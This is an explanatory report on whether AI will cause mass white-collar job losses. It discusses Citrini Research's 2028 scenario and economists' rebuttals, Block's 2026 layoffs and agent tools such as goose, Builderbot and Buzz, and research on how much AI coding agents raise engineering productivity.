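On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research, an investment research firm founded in 2023, and the investor Alap Shah published a long essay that circulated as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), the main part, is written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from a peak in October 2026. Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction".

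The reasoning runs as follows:

1. AI becomes good enough to do much office work. Companies lay off white-collar staff, their profits and share prices rise, and they spend the gains on more AI.
2. The people who lost their jobs find worse ones. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year drives for Uber and makes $45,000. So many others do the same that pay falls for existing drivers too.
3. These households spend less. The best-paid tenth of Americans account for more than half of consumer spending, by Citrini's figures, so a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts non-essential spending by 3% to 4%. Savings delay the effect for a few months.
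4. Companies lose sales, and protect their profits by cutting more staff and buying more AI. The cycle then repeats.
5. Loans go bad, because lenders had counted on office workers' salaries and on steady income from software subscriptions.

Citrini illustrated the fourth step with the software company ServiceNow, which charges by the user. When its customers cut 15% of their staff, they cancel 15% of their licences. ServiceNow then lays off 15% of its own staff and spends the savings on AI. Citrini called this a loop "with no natural brake". Weak sales don't stop such spending, because AI replaces a larger cost. In another of Citrini's examples, a company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million, so its AI budget has quadrupled while its combined spending has fallen from $105 million to $90 million.

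Payment companies do badly in the scenario because AI agents that shop for consumers avoid card fees by paying with stablecoins, digital tokens whose value is tied to a currency. Block earns interchange fees on Cash App cards and a fee on most Square sales, so AI, which cut its payroll, could also reduce its income.

Shares in many of the companies that Citrini named fell on Monday. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith doubted that the scenario had told professional analysts anything new. He thought traders had simply got scared and sold whatever the essay mentioned. The Nasdaq rose 1.1% on Tuesday, according to Claims Journal (2026).

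### How fast companies could replace people

Most of the economists who replied that week thought the scenario very unlikely, but they disputed different steps. Flight (2026), in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, replied on 24 February and focused on the speed of adoption. Businesses usually adopt a new technology slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the easy uses run out. Citadel Securities (2026) noted that survey data on daily use of AI at work looked stable and that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year. These figures were evidence against claims that mass replacement had already begun, but weaker evidence about 2027, and Citrini itself wrote that the loops "have not begun".

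Flight also argued that replacing office workers would take far more computing power than companies then used. The extra demand would raise the price of computing, and companies would stop replacing people with AI on any task where AI cost more. This limit is real but may be far off. Citrini imagined an AI agent doing the $180,000 product manager's work for $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. On those invented numbers, the agent's price would have to rise 75-fold before the person became cheaper.

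### What would happen to the people laid off

In Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht used the principle of comparative advantage to reply to the second step. Suppose AI is 100 times as productive as people at coding and 10 times as productive at caring for patients. AI then gives up 10 units of code for each unit of care it provides, while a person gives up only one. It therefore makes sense to leave care to people even though AI is better at both.

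The argument depends on AI capacity being scarce. If companies could cheaply run as many AI agents as they liked, using some for care would not leave fewer for coding. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee good pay, and Albrecht accepted that wages might fall in some tasks. Citrini's product manager found other work, but at a quarter of the salary.

Albrecht also pointed to cash machines. They made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. Citrini had anticipated this example and argued that AI was different, because earlier inventions created jobs that only people could do. They mainly disagree about whether AI will learn the new jobs as quickly as they appear, which can't be predicted from the history of cash machines.

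### Whether total spending would fall

Citrini's weakest argument was about "Ghost GDP", its term for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Albrecht replied that every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income to somebody. If workers earn less of it, the owners of companies and data centres earn more, and they spend or invest the money. Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, made a similar objection, telling a reporter that the scenario "violates some of the basic accounting in economics".

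In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), Tyler Cowen of George Mason University added that a large supply of new goods would lower prices until most people could afford a lot of them. Cheaper goods would help shoppers but do less for people with mortgages, whose payments stay the same in dollars when their pay falls. Citrini's fifth step depends on those borrowers.

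In the accounting, all output is someone's income, but both can fall together if people spend less and companies respond by producing less. Citrini's scenario includes such a slump, with the economy shrinking for two quarters in a row in 2027.

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models how automation can weaken the economy by reducing consumer spending. In the model, workers spend everything they earn, while the owners of capital save part of their income because they value wealth for its own sake. Workers' share of national income equals the share of tasks that companies have not automated, so as automation spreads, income moves from workers to owners, who save more of it. If governments and central banks don't react, consumer spending falls, companies expect weaker sales and invest less, and output can drop even though productivity has risen.

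In Citrini's scenario, workers' share of the economy falls from 56% to 46%. If owners spent half of the extra 10% and saved the rest, consumer spending would fall by roughly 5% of national income. Investment, government spending or exports would have to fill the gap. Albrecht thought the boom in data centres would help. But in Citrini's scenario, the big technology companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres, or $600 billion to $800 billion a year. Citadel Securities estimated that AI investment was already $650 billion, or 2% of the economy, in early 2026, so spending at about that level would add little new demand.

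Workers could also lose out without a financial crisis or a collapse in demand, if most of the gains from AI went to profits for a long time. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described a precedent, the "Engels' pause", a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised it as a more moderate version of Citrini's worry.

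### Whether the cuts would feed on themselves

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) showed mathematically why companies might keep cutting jobs even if layoffs eventually hurt everyone's sales. A company that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but the loss of that worker's spending is spread across every company in the industry.

In their model, each of N identical companies chooses what share of its jobs to automate. Automating a job saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI, and reduces spending on the industry's products by ℓ. Each further job is harder to automate, and k measures how quickly the difficulty rises. A company acting alone automates a share of (s − ℓ/N)/k, while companies that could agree to maximise their joint profits would automate a share of (s − ℓ)/k.

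Suppose a worker costs $100 and the AI $30, so the saving, s, is $70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay elsewhere and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry's lost sales, ℓ, are $35. With ten companies, each loses only $3.50 of its own sales for every job it automates. Each will therefore automate nearly twice as many jobs as it would under a joint agreement, provided the share of jobs automated stays below 100% in both cases. Profits and employment both end up lower than under the agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concluded that a tax on each automated job could correct this, but that a universal basic income would not, because it leaves each company's incentive to automate unchanged.

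The model supports part of Citrini's chain but not the loop. Neither formula includes the level of sales, so in the basic model a fall in demand does not lead a company to automate more. The result also depends on how much of their lost pay workers recover, which the model takes as given. If they recovered all of it, ℓ would be zero and companies would not automate too much.

Albrecht argued that falling prices would slow the loop. As AI makes a service cheaper, people buy more of it, and any revenue a company such as ServiceNow loses is money its customers save. Prices usually work this way, though Albrecht accepted that panics and downward spirals sometimes happen.

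### What governments and central banks could do

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a central bank that keeps the economy at full employment turns the slump into a boom. At first, automation reduces the demand for workers, so to keep everyone employed the bank has to accept higher prices, which lower real wages. Later, weak consumer spending may require interest rates below zero, which central banks can't easily set. Fornaro and Wolf therefore also suggested employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour. They stressed that they were not predicting a slump.

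Smith considered a crash unlikely and thought governments would know how to deal with one. Salman Ahmed of the fund manager Fidelity International expected politicians to act to protect workers displaced by AI, because unemployment influences policy. Citrini expected them to argue while the economy got worse. This disagreement is mostly about politics, and economic theory can't predict how quickly a government will act.

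Citadel Securities argued that a lasting fall in demand would require, among other things, the replacement of nearly all human labour. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a partial shift from labour to capital can be enough if policy fails to respond.

### Why Block stood out

Lichtenberg's article on the Citadel Securities reply appeared at 3:35 pm New York time on 26 February. The stock market closed 25 minutes later, and Block then announced its cuts.

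Block was not the first company to link thousands of job losses to AI. Salesforce had already cut 4,000 customer support jobs as AI took over some of the work, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, had said he needed "less heads". Other employers were vaguer about AI's role. Microsoft let 15,000 people go in 2025 without citing AI as the reason.

Block stood out for the share of its staff it cut, more than 40%, and for its strong finances. Falling sales usually explain large layoffs, but Block's gross profit had just grown 24%. Employees elsewhere could no longer assume that their jobs were safe because their company was doing well. Dorsey also predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year. Stephen Innes, the market commentator who had noted how openly Block blamed AI, called it "a public case study", Kurtenbach reported.

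The announcement also fitted the first step of Citrini's chain, in which companies cut staff, earn more and see their shares rise, but any well-received cost-cutting plan would fit it too. The later steps distinguish the scenario, and Block's results could not show whether those would follow. Albrecht counts 160 million workers in the United States, so even if every job Block cut had been American, it would have cut only about one in 40,000 US jobs. The direct effect on consumer spending was negligible. Any larger effect would have to come from other companies copying Block's cuts.

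### Reactions to the announcement

Anton Korinek, an economist who studies the effects of advanced AI, told Angelo that Block's cuts "may be" the beginning of a trend. He said that AI had advanced rapidly in the previous few months, and that once a few companies had started, "competitive forces may induce others to follow suit". Angelo went further, writing that Block's move vindicated some of the fears of AI "doomers".

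Claudia Sahm, also an economist, rejected the prediction in *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible* (2026). She argued that Block was not typical of the tens of millions of American businesses and that Dorsey had other options. Her second point applies even if AI had made Block's staff more productive.

In a paper dated 2 March, four days after the announcement, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas used Block as evidence that companies were heading towards excessive automation. They wrote that Dorsey had said AI made many of the roles unnecessary. In his letter, Dorsey had been less direct, claiming that a smaller team with AI tools could do more.

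Some of the best-known political comments came before Block's news and were about the wider fear of job losses from AI. Yared called Citrini's essay "an interesting piece of science fiction". In remarks that Fortune published on 25 February, Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, warned that millions of white-collar workers would lose their jobs within 18 months. Fortune also reported a milder view that day from Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, who said society should start preparing for job losses. Because there were so many warnings in a single month, it would be very hard to trace any change in public opinion between January and March to Block alone.

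For people in technology, the cuts also cast doubt on the popular advice to learn to use AI early, which Shumer had called the biggest advantage his readers could have. Block's staff worked at a company that built its own AI tools, and Estrada reported on a woman who had joined it to work on AI and lost her job within weeks.

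## How did Block say AI would let fewer people do the work?

Block expected AI to save labour in two ways. AI agents would write and check most of the code for its products, and an AI system that tracked the whole company's work would take over much of what managers do. Block has since published a fair number of figures about coding but hardly any about management.

### How goose works

Block began developing goose in early 2024 and released it as open-source software a year later. In March 2025 Block described it as a framework for connecting language models to real-world actions.

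A language model on its own only produces text. It can write a command that would search a database, but it can't run the command. With goose it can, through a loop:

1. The user describes a task. The software sends the description to a language model, along with a list of available tools, such as a file editor, a database or an email account.
2. The model replies with a request to use one of the tools, for example to open a particular file.
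3. The software carries out the request and sends the result back to the model.
4. The model reads the result and picks the next step. The loop continues until the task is finished or the model needs an answer from the user.

Block built goose to work with different companies' models so it wouldn't depend on one supplier, according to Pulse 2.0's *Block*. The company also helped Anthropic develop the Model Context Protocol, now a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data.

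Finance chief Amrita Ahuja gave the example of a risk underwriting model, which estimates how likely customers are to repay and helps decide who gets a loan. Building it had once taken a full quarter, but with the new tools staff finished it in a fraction of the time, she told Estrada (2026), in *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*.

Block hasn't published the steps, but such a job might go like this. An analyst asks for a model that predicts which Cash App Borrow customers will repay. The language model requests a list of the records in the database, then writes a query for past loans and the borrowers' spending, and goose runs it. The language model then writes code that looks for patterns in most of those loans and tests its predictions on the rest. If the code fails, goose sends back the error message and the language model tries again. It could try dozens of versions in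 the time an analyst needs for one or two.

The analyst still has to check the result. A common mistake is to include information that the lender would have only after making the loan, which makes a model look far better in tests than it is in use. Block would also want to try the model on new borrowers and wait for their loans to fall due, which no agent can speed up. Ahuja gave no exact time for the job and did not compare the new model's accuracy with the old one's.

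### Builderbot and the final human decision

Block has hundreds of millions of lines of code across hundreds of separate services, and most AI coding tools work well only within one part of such a codebase. To address this, Block developed Builderbot, an internal system built on goose that coordinates several agents across all of the code. Block (2026) described it in June.

An employee can tag Builderbot in Slack with a short description of a fault or a new feature. It can also pick up jobs from engineers' task lists. It researches the code, writes the change on a separate copy, submits it for review, monitors the automated tests and makes corrections. Staff can follow its progress in the Slack thread and redirect the bot there. Builderbot has no access to customer data, so it could not do all of a job like the risk model, which needs that data.

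AI agents also do most of the reviewing, according to Block's *Protecting Our Systems with Intelligence*. Several agents examine a proposed change at once, each with its own instructions. One might check payments code against card-security rules while another looks for weaknesses in the login system. The software combines their findings into one report. Block also has agents read reports of past failures and suggest new checks, which people review.

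A person then decides whether the change goes into production. In early April, Builderbot was making 15% of production code changes with no human involvement beyond that decision, according to Block. Block's engineers describe the human role as "the final stamp of approval rather than the initial analysis".

How well this protects customers depends on how closely the approver checks each change. By June, Builderbot was completing about 1,500 changes a week, or 300 every working day. Block has not published how long approvers spend on each change or how often they reject one. An approver who reads only the AI's report could easily miss a mistake that the AI reviewers missed.

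Engineers directed more of the work on the other 85% of changes, but those also involved AI. By June, Pulse 2.0 reported, AI agents were helping to write and review nearly all production code changes. Quimby's blog post *Block Just Cut 40% of Its Engineers. BuilderBot Writes the Code Now* quotes an interview in which Owen Jennings, Block's business lead, said that the company's staff no longer write code by hand. According to Quimby's account of the interview, teams that once had 14 people now have three or four.

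### The case for fewer managers

In his February letter, Dorsey said Block would build an AI model to run its operations, without explaining how. He did so on 31 March 2026 in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay he wrote with Roelof Botha, a Block board member from the venture capital firm Sequoia.

Dorsey and Botha say one leader can manage at most three to eight people, so a large organisation needs layers. The Roman army put eight soldiers under one leader, ten of those groups under a centurion, and so on up to a legion of about 5,000. Each layer collected information from below and passed orders down. Dorsey and Botha see this as the main job of middle managers today, and think it slows companies down because information has to pass through every layer.

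The shoe retailer Zappos and Spotify both tried to do without hierarchy. Zappos abolished management titles and lost many staff, and Spotify went back towards ordinary management as it grew. Dorsey and Botha argue that these companies had no way other than hierarchy to move information between thousands of people, and that AI now provides one. Block's staff work remotely, so most of their plans, decisions and problems are already in writing. An AI system could read these records and keep an up-to-date picture of what each team is building and what is holding it up. Employees could consult this "world model" instead of waiting for a manager to tell them.

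A second model would do the same for customers, using their payment data. In one of the essay's examples, the system detects that a restaurant is heading into a slow season, puts together a short-term loan and offers it before the owner asks. No product manager decided to create that offer. When the system can't put together something a customer needs, the missing piece goes on the list of things to build. If the essay is right, AI could take over work from some product managers as well as from middle managers.

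Block already had early versions of the customer side. Moneybot alerts Cash App users to forgotten subscriptions, and Managerbot warns Square merchants about problems such as rising food costs. In May, Block reported that Cash App customers were five times more likely to return to Moneybot after taking an action it recommended. People who act on a suggestion were probably keener users already, so the figure doesn't show that the advice brought them back.

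Dorsey and Botha would reduce the company to three roles:

- *Individual contributors* build and run one part of the system, such as lending, and are specialists in it.
- *Directly responsible individuals* take charge of a problem that cuts across teams. One might spend 90 days trying to keep a certain type of merchant from leaving, with the authority to draw on several teams.
- *Player-coaches* help other staff develop while still writing code or designing products themselves.

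Under the essay's plan, Block would have no permanent layer of middle managers, a change Munis (2026) described in Fortune as the job's "complete extinction". But removing that layer could explain only part of Block's cuts, which exceeded 4,000 jobs. A company of 10,205 people would have about 1,275 managers if each had eight direct reports, or about 3,400 if each had only three. Block would also still need player-coaches under this plan.

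Managers also do more than pass on information. Suppose two directly responsible individuals want the same lending engineers for the next 90 days. The essay gives both full authority to take them. An AI system could show that their plans clash, but someone would still have to choose between them, and Dorsey and Botha don't say who. They accept that people should make ethical and high-stakes decisions, and that people notice things an AI system can't, such as whether colleagues trust each other. They wrote that Block was in the early stages of the change and that parts of it would probably break before they worked. They gave no figures on how much coordination AI was already doing.

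### Buzz and Builderlab

At first, AI added to the coordination work that Dorsey and Botha wanted it to remove. Block's employees each worked alone with an agent, copied the results into Slack and pasted their colleagues' replies back to it. "Agents made individual work faster and teamwork slower," the engineers wrote in Block's *Buzz!*, because every handover needed a person to explain what had happened.

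Block's solution was Buzz, a workspace where people and AI agents share channels, files and code. Block's *Introducing Buzz* (2026) announced it on 21 July as free, open-source software. According to PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026), Dorsey said Block had built Buzz so the company would depend less on Slack and on GitHub, where many companies store their code.

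Most workplace agents use a person's account, so colleagues can't always tell who wrote a message. In Buzz, each agent is a separate member and signs everything it does with its own cryptographic key. Its owner signs a permission that sets out what it may do. If someone steals the agent's key, the company can block the agent without locking out its owner.

One of Block's engineers described a typical way of using it. An advanced model acts as the lead agent and keeps track of the whole job, while cheaper, faster agents research, write and test the code. Colleagues can see the discussion and change its direction, and a person makes the final decision. The lead agent does some of a team leader's work, such as dividing up tasks and following their progress, but coordinating other agents is easier than coordinating 6,000 employees with their own views about what matters.

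Buzz was unfinished when it came out. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Block had not completed Buzz's approval gates, which make an automated process wait for a person's consent, and had published no figures on other companies' use of Buzz.

In November 2026 Block launched Builderlab, a platform for other businesses based on Buzz. *Block Builderlab Launch Event 2026* (Faye, 2026) reports that at the launch Block presented agents as named teammates whose work a company can audit. According to *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, Dorsey said that Block had built the tools because it needed them and was opening them up because the business opportunity was much larger than Block itself. Block now has a commercial reason to present its own use of AI as a success.

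### What the productivity figures measure

Most of Block's figures are about software engineering. The figures in the table come from what Block told investors in February and May, its June account of Builderbot, and VectorShift's summary of the August earnings call.

| Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Production code shipped per engineer | September 2025 to February 2026 | up more than 40% |
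| Production code changes per engineer | January to mid-April 2026 | "up over 2.5x" |
| Code changes per engineer | start of 2026 to the August call | up 150% |
| Share of changes made almost entirely by Builderbot | early April 2026 | 15% |
| Share of changes made by Builderbot | June 2026 | about 15% |
| Incident rate after a production code change | first quarter of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | down more than 70% |
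| Incident rate after a production code change | fourth quarter of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | down more than 40% |

"Up over 2.5x" could mean two and a half times the January rate or three and a half times. SiliconANGLE (2026) read it as two and a half times, which matches the 150% rise reported in August. Output per engineer had therefore grown little, if at all, since April. Builderbot's share of changes didn't grow between April and June either. Dorsey had told investors in February that AI tools were improving faster every week. These figures show no acceleration after the spring, though Block may have repeated older numbers.

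Only the 40% figure was available when Block announced the cuts. If each engineer produces 40% more, a company can get the same output from 29% fewer engineers. An earlier measure gives a similar number. Dhanji Prasanna, Block's chief technology officer, had set a target of saving 25% of manual hours across the company, and engineers reported saving eight to ten hours a week, according to Sequoia. Block cut its staff by about 41%, so either the tools had to improve further or the company had to drop some projects, as Dorsey's call for "extreme focus" suggests it would.

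Output per engineer can rise just because there are fewer engineers. If a company lays off four of its ten engineers and the other six make as many code changes as all ten did, output per engineer rises by 67%. The February figure isn't affected by this because it came before the large cut, but the period from January to mid-April includes the cut. Quimby put the cut in engineering staff at over 40%. If it was 40%, the 150% rise in code changes per engineer means that total changes rose by about half. That is still a large gain for a smaller team, provided the changes were as substantial as before.

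The code changes may have been less substantial. A change can be anything from a spelling correction to a product launch, and agents make it easy to split a job into many small changes. Researchers outside Block have tested AI coding with better measures. In August, Dorsey told investors that AI was making software easier to build, but that knowing what to build was harder, in remarks published by Block (2026). Competitors can use much the same AI models, and Dorsey argued in his letter that quarter that Block's advantage in AI came from the infrastructure it owns and not from the models, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

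Finished products are a better measure. Square shipped 130 features in the first half of 2026, according to VectorShift, but that number is hard to interpret without one for an earlier period. In 2025, Cash App's Pools, which lets groups collect money for a shared expense, took about three months from idea to launch. American Banker's *How 'goose' is adding juice to Block's earnings* reported that Dorsey said this was much faster than in the past and gave AI some of the credit. Block had also changed how it managed projects.

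Faster coding doesn't help a payments company if it causes more failures, so the incident rate matters. Block credited its lower rate to both AI and a wider effort to improve reliability. Its two comparisons together imply that the rate had already halved by the end of 2025, when Block still had over 10,000 staff. Splitting work into smaller changes would also lower the rate. If 1,000 changes cause ten incidents, and Block splits the same work into 2,500 changes that cause the same ten, the rate falls by 60% but customers notice no difference. Block hasn't published the total number of incidents, which would show whether incidents fell.

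Ahuja preferred to measure **gross profit per employee**, which covers the whole company. It had doubled between 2019 and 2025, and she told Estrada that it would double again to about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. Most of that increase would come from the layoffs. If Block had kept all 10,205 employees and still made the $12.2 billion in gross profit it forecast in February, the figure would have been about $1.2 million. The measure also counts profit from lending more money, which may have little to do with how productive the staff are.

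Block has published much less about customer support, compliance, risk and sales than about coding. In May it reported that every employee was using AI, which does not show how much more they got done. In February, Ahuja told investors that some automation projects were almost fully in place and others were at an earlier stage, but Block did not list them in her published remarks. She told Estrada that Block had no company-wide target for the size of the cuts. Managers had planned them from the bottom up, with instructions to protect the reliability of Block's platforms, its compliance and risk work, and its plans for new products. Block was still adding people in sales. In the first quarter of 2026, it expanded the team that visits merchants, in the United States and abroad, because the visits were bringing in profitable business.

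## What does AI do to software engineering work?

Block's productivity figures came from the company itself. Researchers have also measured AI coding tools at other companies and in open-source projects, and the largest studies from 2026 found productivity gains, though usually smaller than a doubling of output. Such gains don't necessarily lead to fewer jobs, because a team can write code faster without shipping much more, and a company that ships more may not want fewer engineers.

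### From faster coding to fewer engineers

Suppose an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code and the rest on design, meetings, reviewing colleagues' work and fixing bugs. An AI tool makes the coding three times as fast. Coding now takes 10% of the old week and everything else still takes 70%, so the same work takes 80% of the time, or four days instead of five. Spending the fifth day on more of the same work would raise output by 25%.

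In general, if a share *p* of the week's work becomes *s* times as fast, the same work takes 1 − *p* + *p*/*s* of the old time. In this example, the saving would be at most 30%, even if AI wrote the code instantly. To save 40% of the week with a threefold speed-up, AI would have to speed up 60% of the work, including much besides coding.

A team may gain less from AI than its individual engineers do, because someone has to review and test new code before customers can use it. If the engineers write 25% more code but can review only 10% more, the team ships 10% more and the rest waits for review.

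The number of engineers a company needs is the amount of software it wants divided by the output of each engineer. If output per engineer rises 25%, the company can produce the same software with 20% fewer engineers. But a company with a long list of things to build might want 25% more software at the lower cost and keep everyone.

### METR's trials with and without AI

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, ran the best-known experiment on AI's effect on coding speed in early 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5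 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The result is now dated because the tools were much weaker, but the gap between belief and outcome is still a reason to distrust engineers' own estimates.

Other early research was more favourable. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises a randomised trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in which productivity rose by 26% on average. Junior developers gained most, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. METR had tested only developers who knew their code well, which may explain much of the difference in results.

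METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results on 24 February, two days before Block announced its cuts. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but neither result was precise enough to rule out the possibility that AI had no effect.

METR also concluded that the trial no longer worked, because many developers did not want to do half their tasks without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial, and one described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most.

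For example, a developer might have ten tasks of ten hours each, where AI would halve the time for five and not change the rest. AI would then save 25% of the total time. But if the developer leaves out of the trial three of the tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving is only 14%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR believed the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger. It is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials that assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI. The last option would stop people from holding back tasks but make it even harder to recruit those who like AI most.

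In a METR survey of technical workers published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. One likely reason is that people use AI for extra jobs they would not have bothered to do by hand. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong developers' estimates had been in 2025.

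### How much more companies ship

Researchers who study company records don't need anyone to give up AI. They usually count pull requests. A pull request is an engineer's proposed change to the code, which colleagues review before someone merges it into the main version.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's introduction of two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. They took engineers who used either one in the first full week of January 2026 and estimated how many pull requests those engineers would have merged without the agents, based on colleagues who never used them. By the end of April, the users had merged 24% more than the estimate, with an uncertainty range of about 15% to 34%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance.

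All of these engineers already had older versions of GitHub Copilot, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents to earlier AI tools. The full effect of AI was probably larger. But the engineers chose whether to use the agents, and those who did may have been about to become more productive anyway. The three researchers also work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

A second study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed a mid-sized business software company for longer. It analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

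The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate AI's share of the increase, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to other developers in the same month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as they used it more, reaching 1.46 times the earlier level.

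The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at about the same time in early 2026. Better models and automated reviewers may have caused it, but so may changes unrelated to AI. He and colleagues therefore put AI's effect between 1.5 and 2.09 times. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because two other statistical methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, though these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

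The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The age of the code mattered more. Developers gained 44% in repositories created since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, where the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. A company with a lot of old code should expect a smaller gain than the average.

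By April 2026, the company was spending $856 a month on Claude Code for each developer who submitted code, up from $42 the previous July. That is about $10,000 a year, or roughly 5% of the $200,000 or so that an analyst expected Block to save for each job it cut. At that rate, spending on AI would offset little of the saving from a smaller staff.

AI companies have reported larger increases in output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming each line of code was worth as much as before, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieved, though others at METR disagreed.

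Epoch AI, a research group, used AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to do the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex repository. In the second quarter of 2026, an estimated 8% of the contributors' working days produced work that would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours, up from 1% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the contributors would have built less or built it differently. The contributors also work on AI tools professionally, so other companies may not benefit as much from using AI.

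### Review, defects and maintenance

At the company with the doubling target, reviewing became the bottleneck. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied increasingly on automated review:

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
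|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

People were therefore reading less of the code, and often approved what they did read without comment. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss faults nobody has noticed yet, and don't show whether the code will be harder to change in a few years.

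Evidence from a wider group of companies is less reassuring. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, collects data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, individual developers in this data were still producing more in May 2026, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. Block reported a falling incident rate over a similar period, so faster coding doesn't have to cause more failures, but companies need to spend some of the time they save on checking.

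Researchers disagree about whether AI-written code is harder to maintain. An earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor found that output rose at first, but the increase faded within three months and the code became more complex. Other work cited by He and colleagues found that code written by agents needs rewriting more often. But in a controlled experiment, developers had no more trouble changing code that others had written with AI's help than code written without it. If AI-written code is harder to maintain, a company that cuts engineers now will have fewer people who understand the code when problems appear.

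### What coding agents could do in February and December 2026

METR rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on its estimates of how long each task takes a human expert. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A METR researcher described this result in an early 2026 essay, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, and already thought that forecasts made in January had been much too cautious. METR (2026) later corrected an error that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a quarter, so the true figure may have been closer to four hours.

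By the end of February, METR had also measured the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that it needed much longer ones to keep up with the models. So when Block announced its cuts, an agent could often complete a well-defined programming task that would take a person half a day, but an engineer still had to find out which attempts had failed.

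By December 2026, the strongest AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A more precise estimate is difficult because, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks.

The best model overall isn't always the best at coding. In Epoch AI's combined scores from autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first across all subjects. On software engineering it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on the paper's own test of valuable professional work but called it "bad at software engineering".

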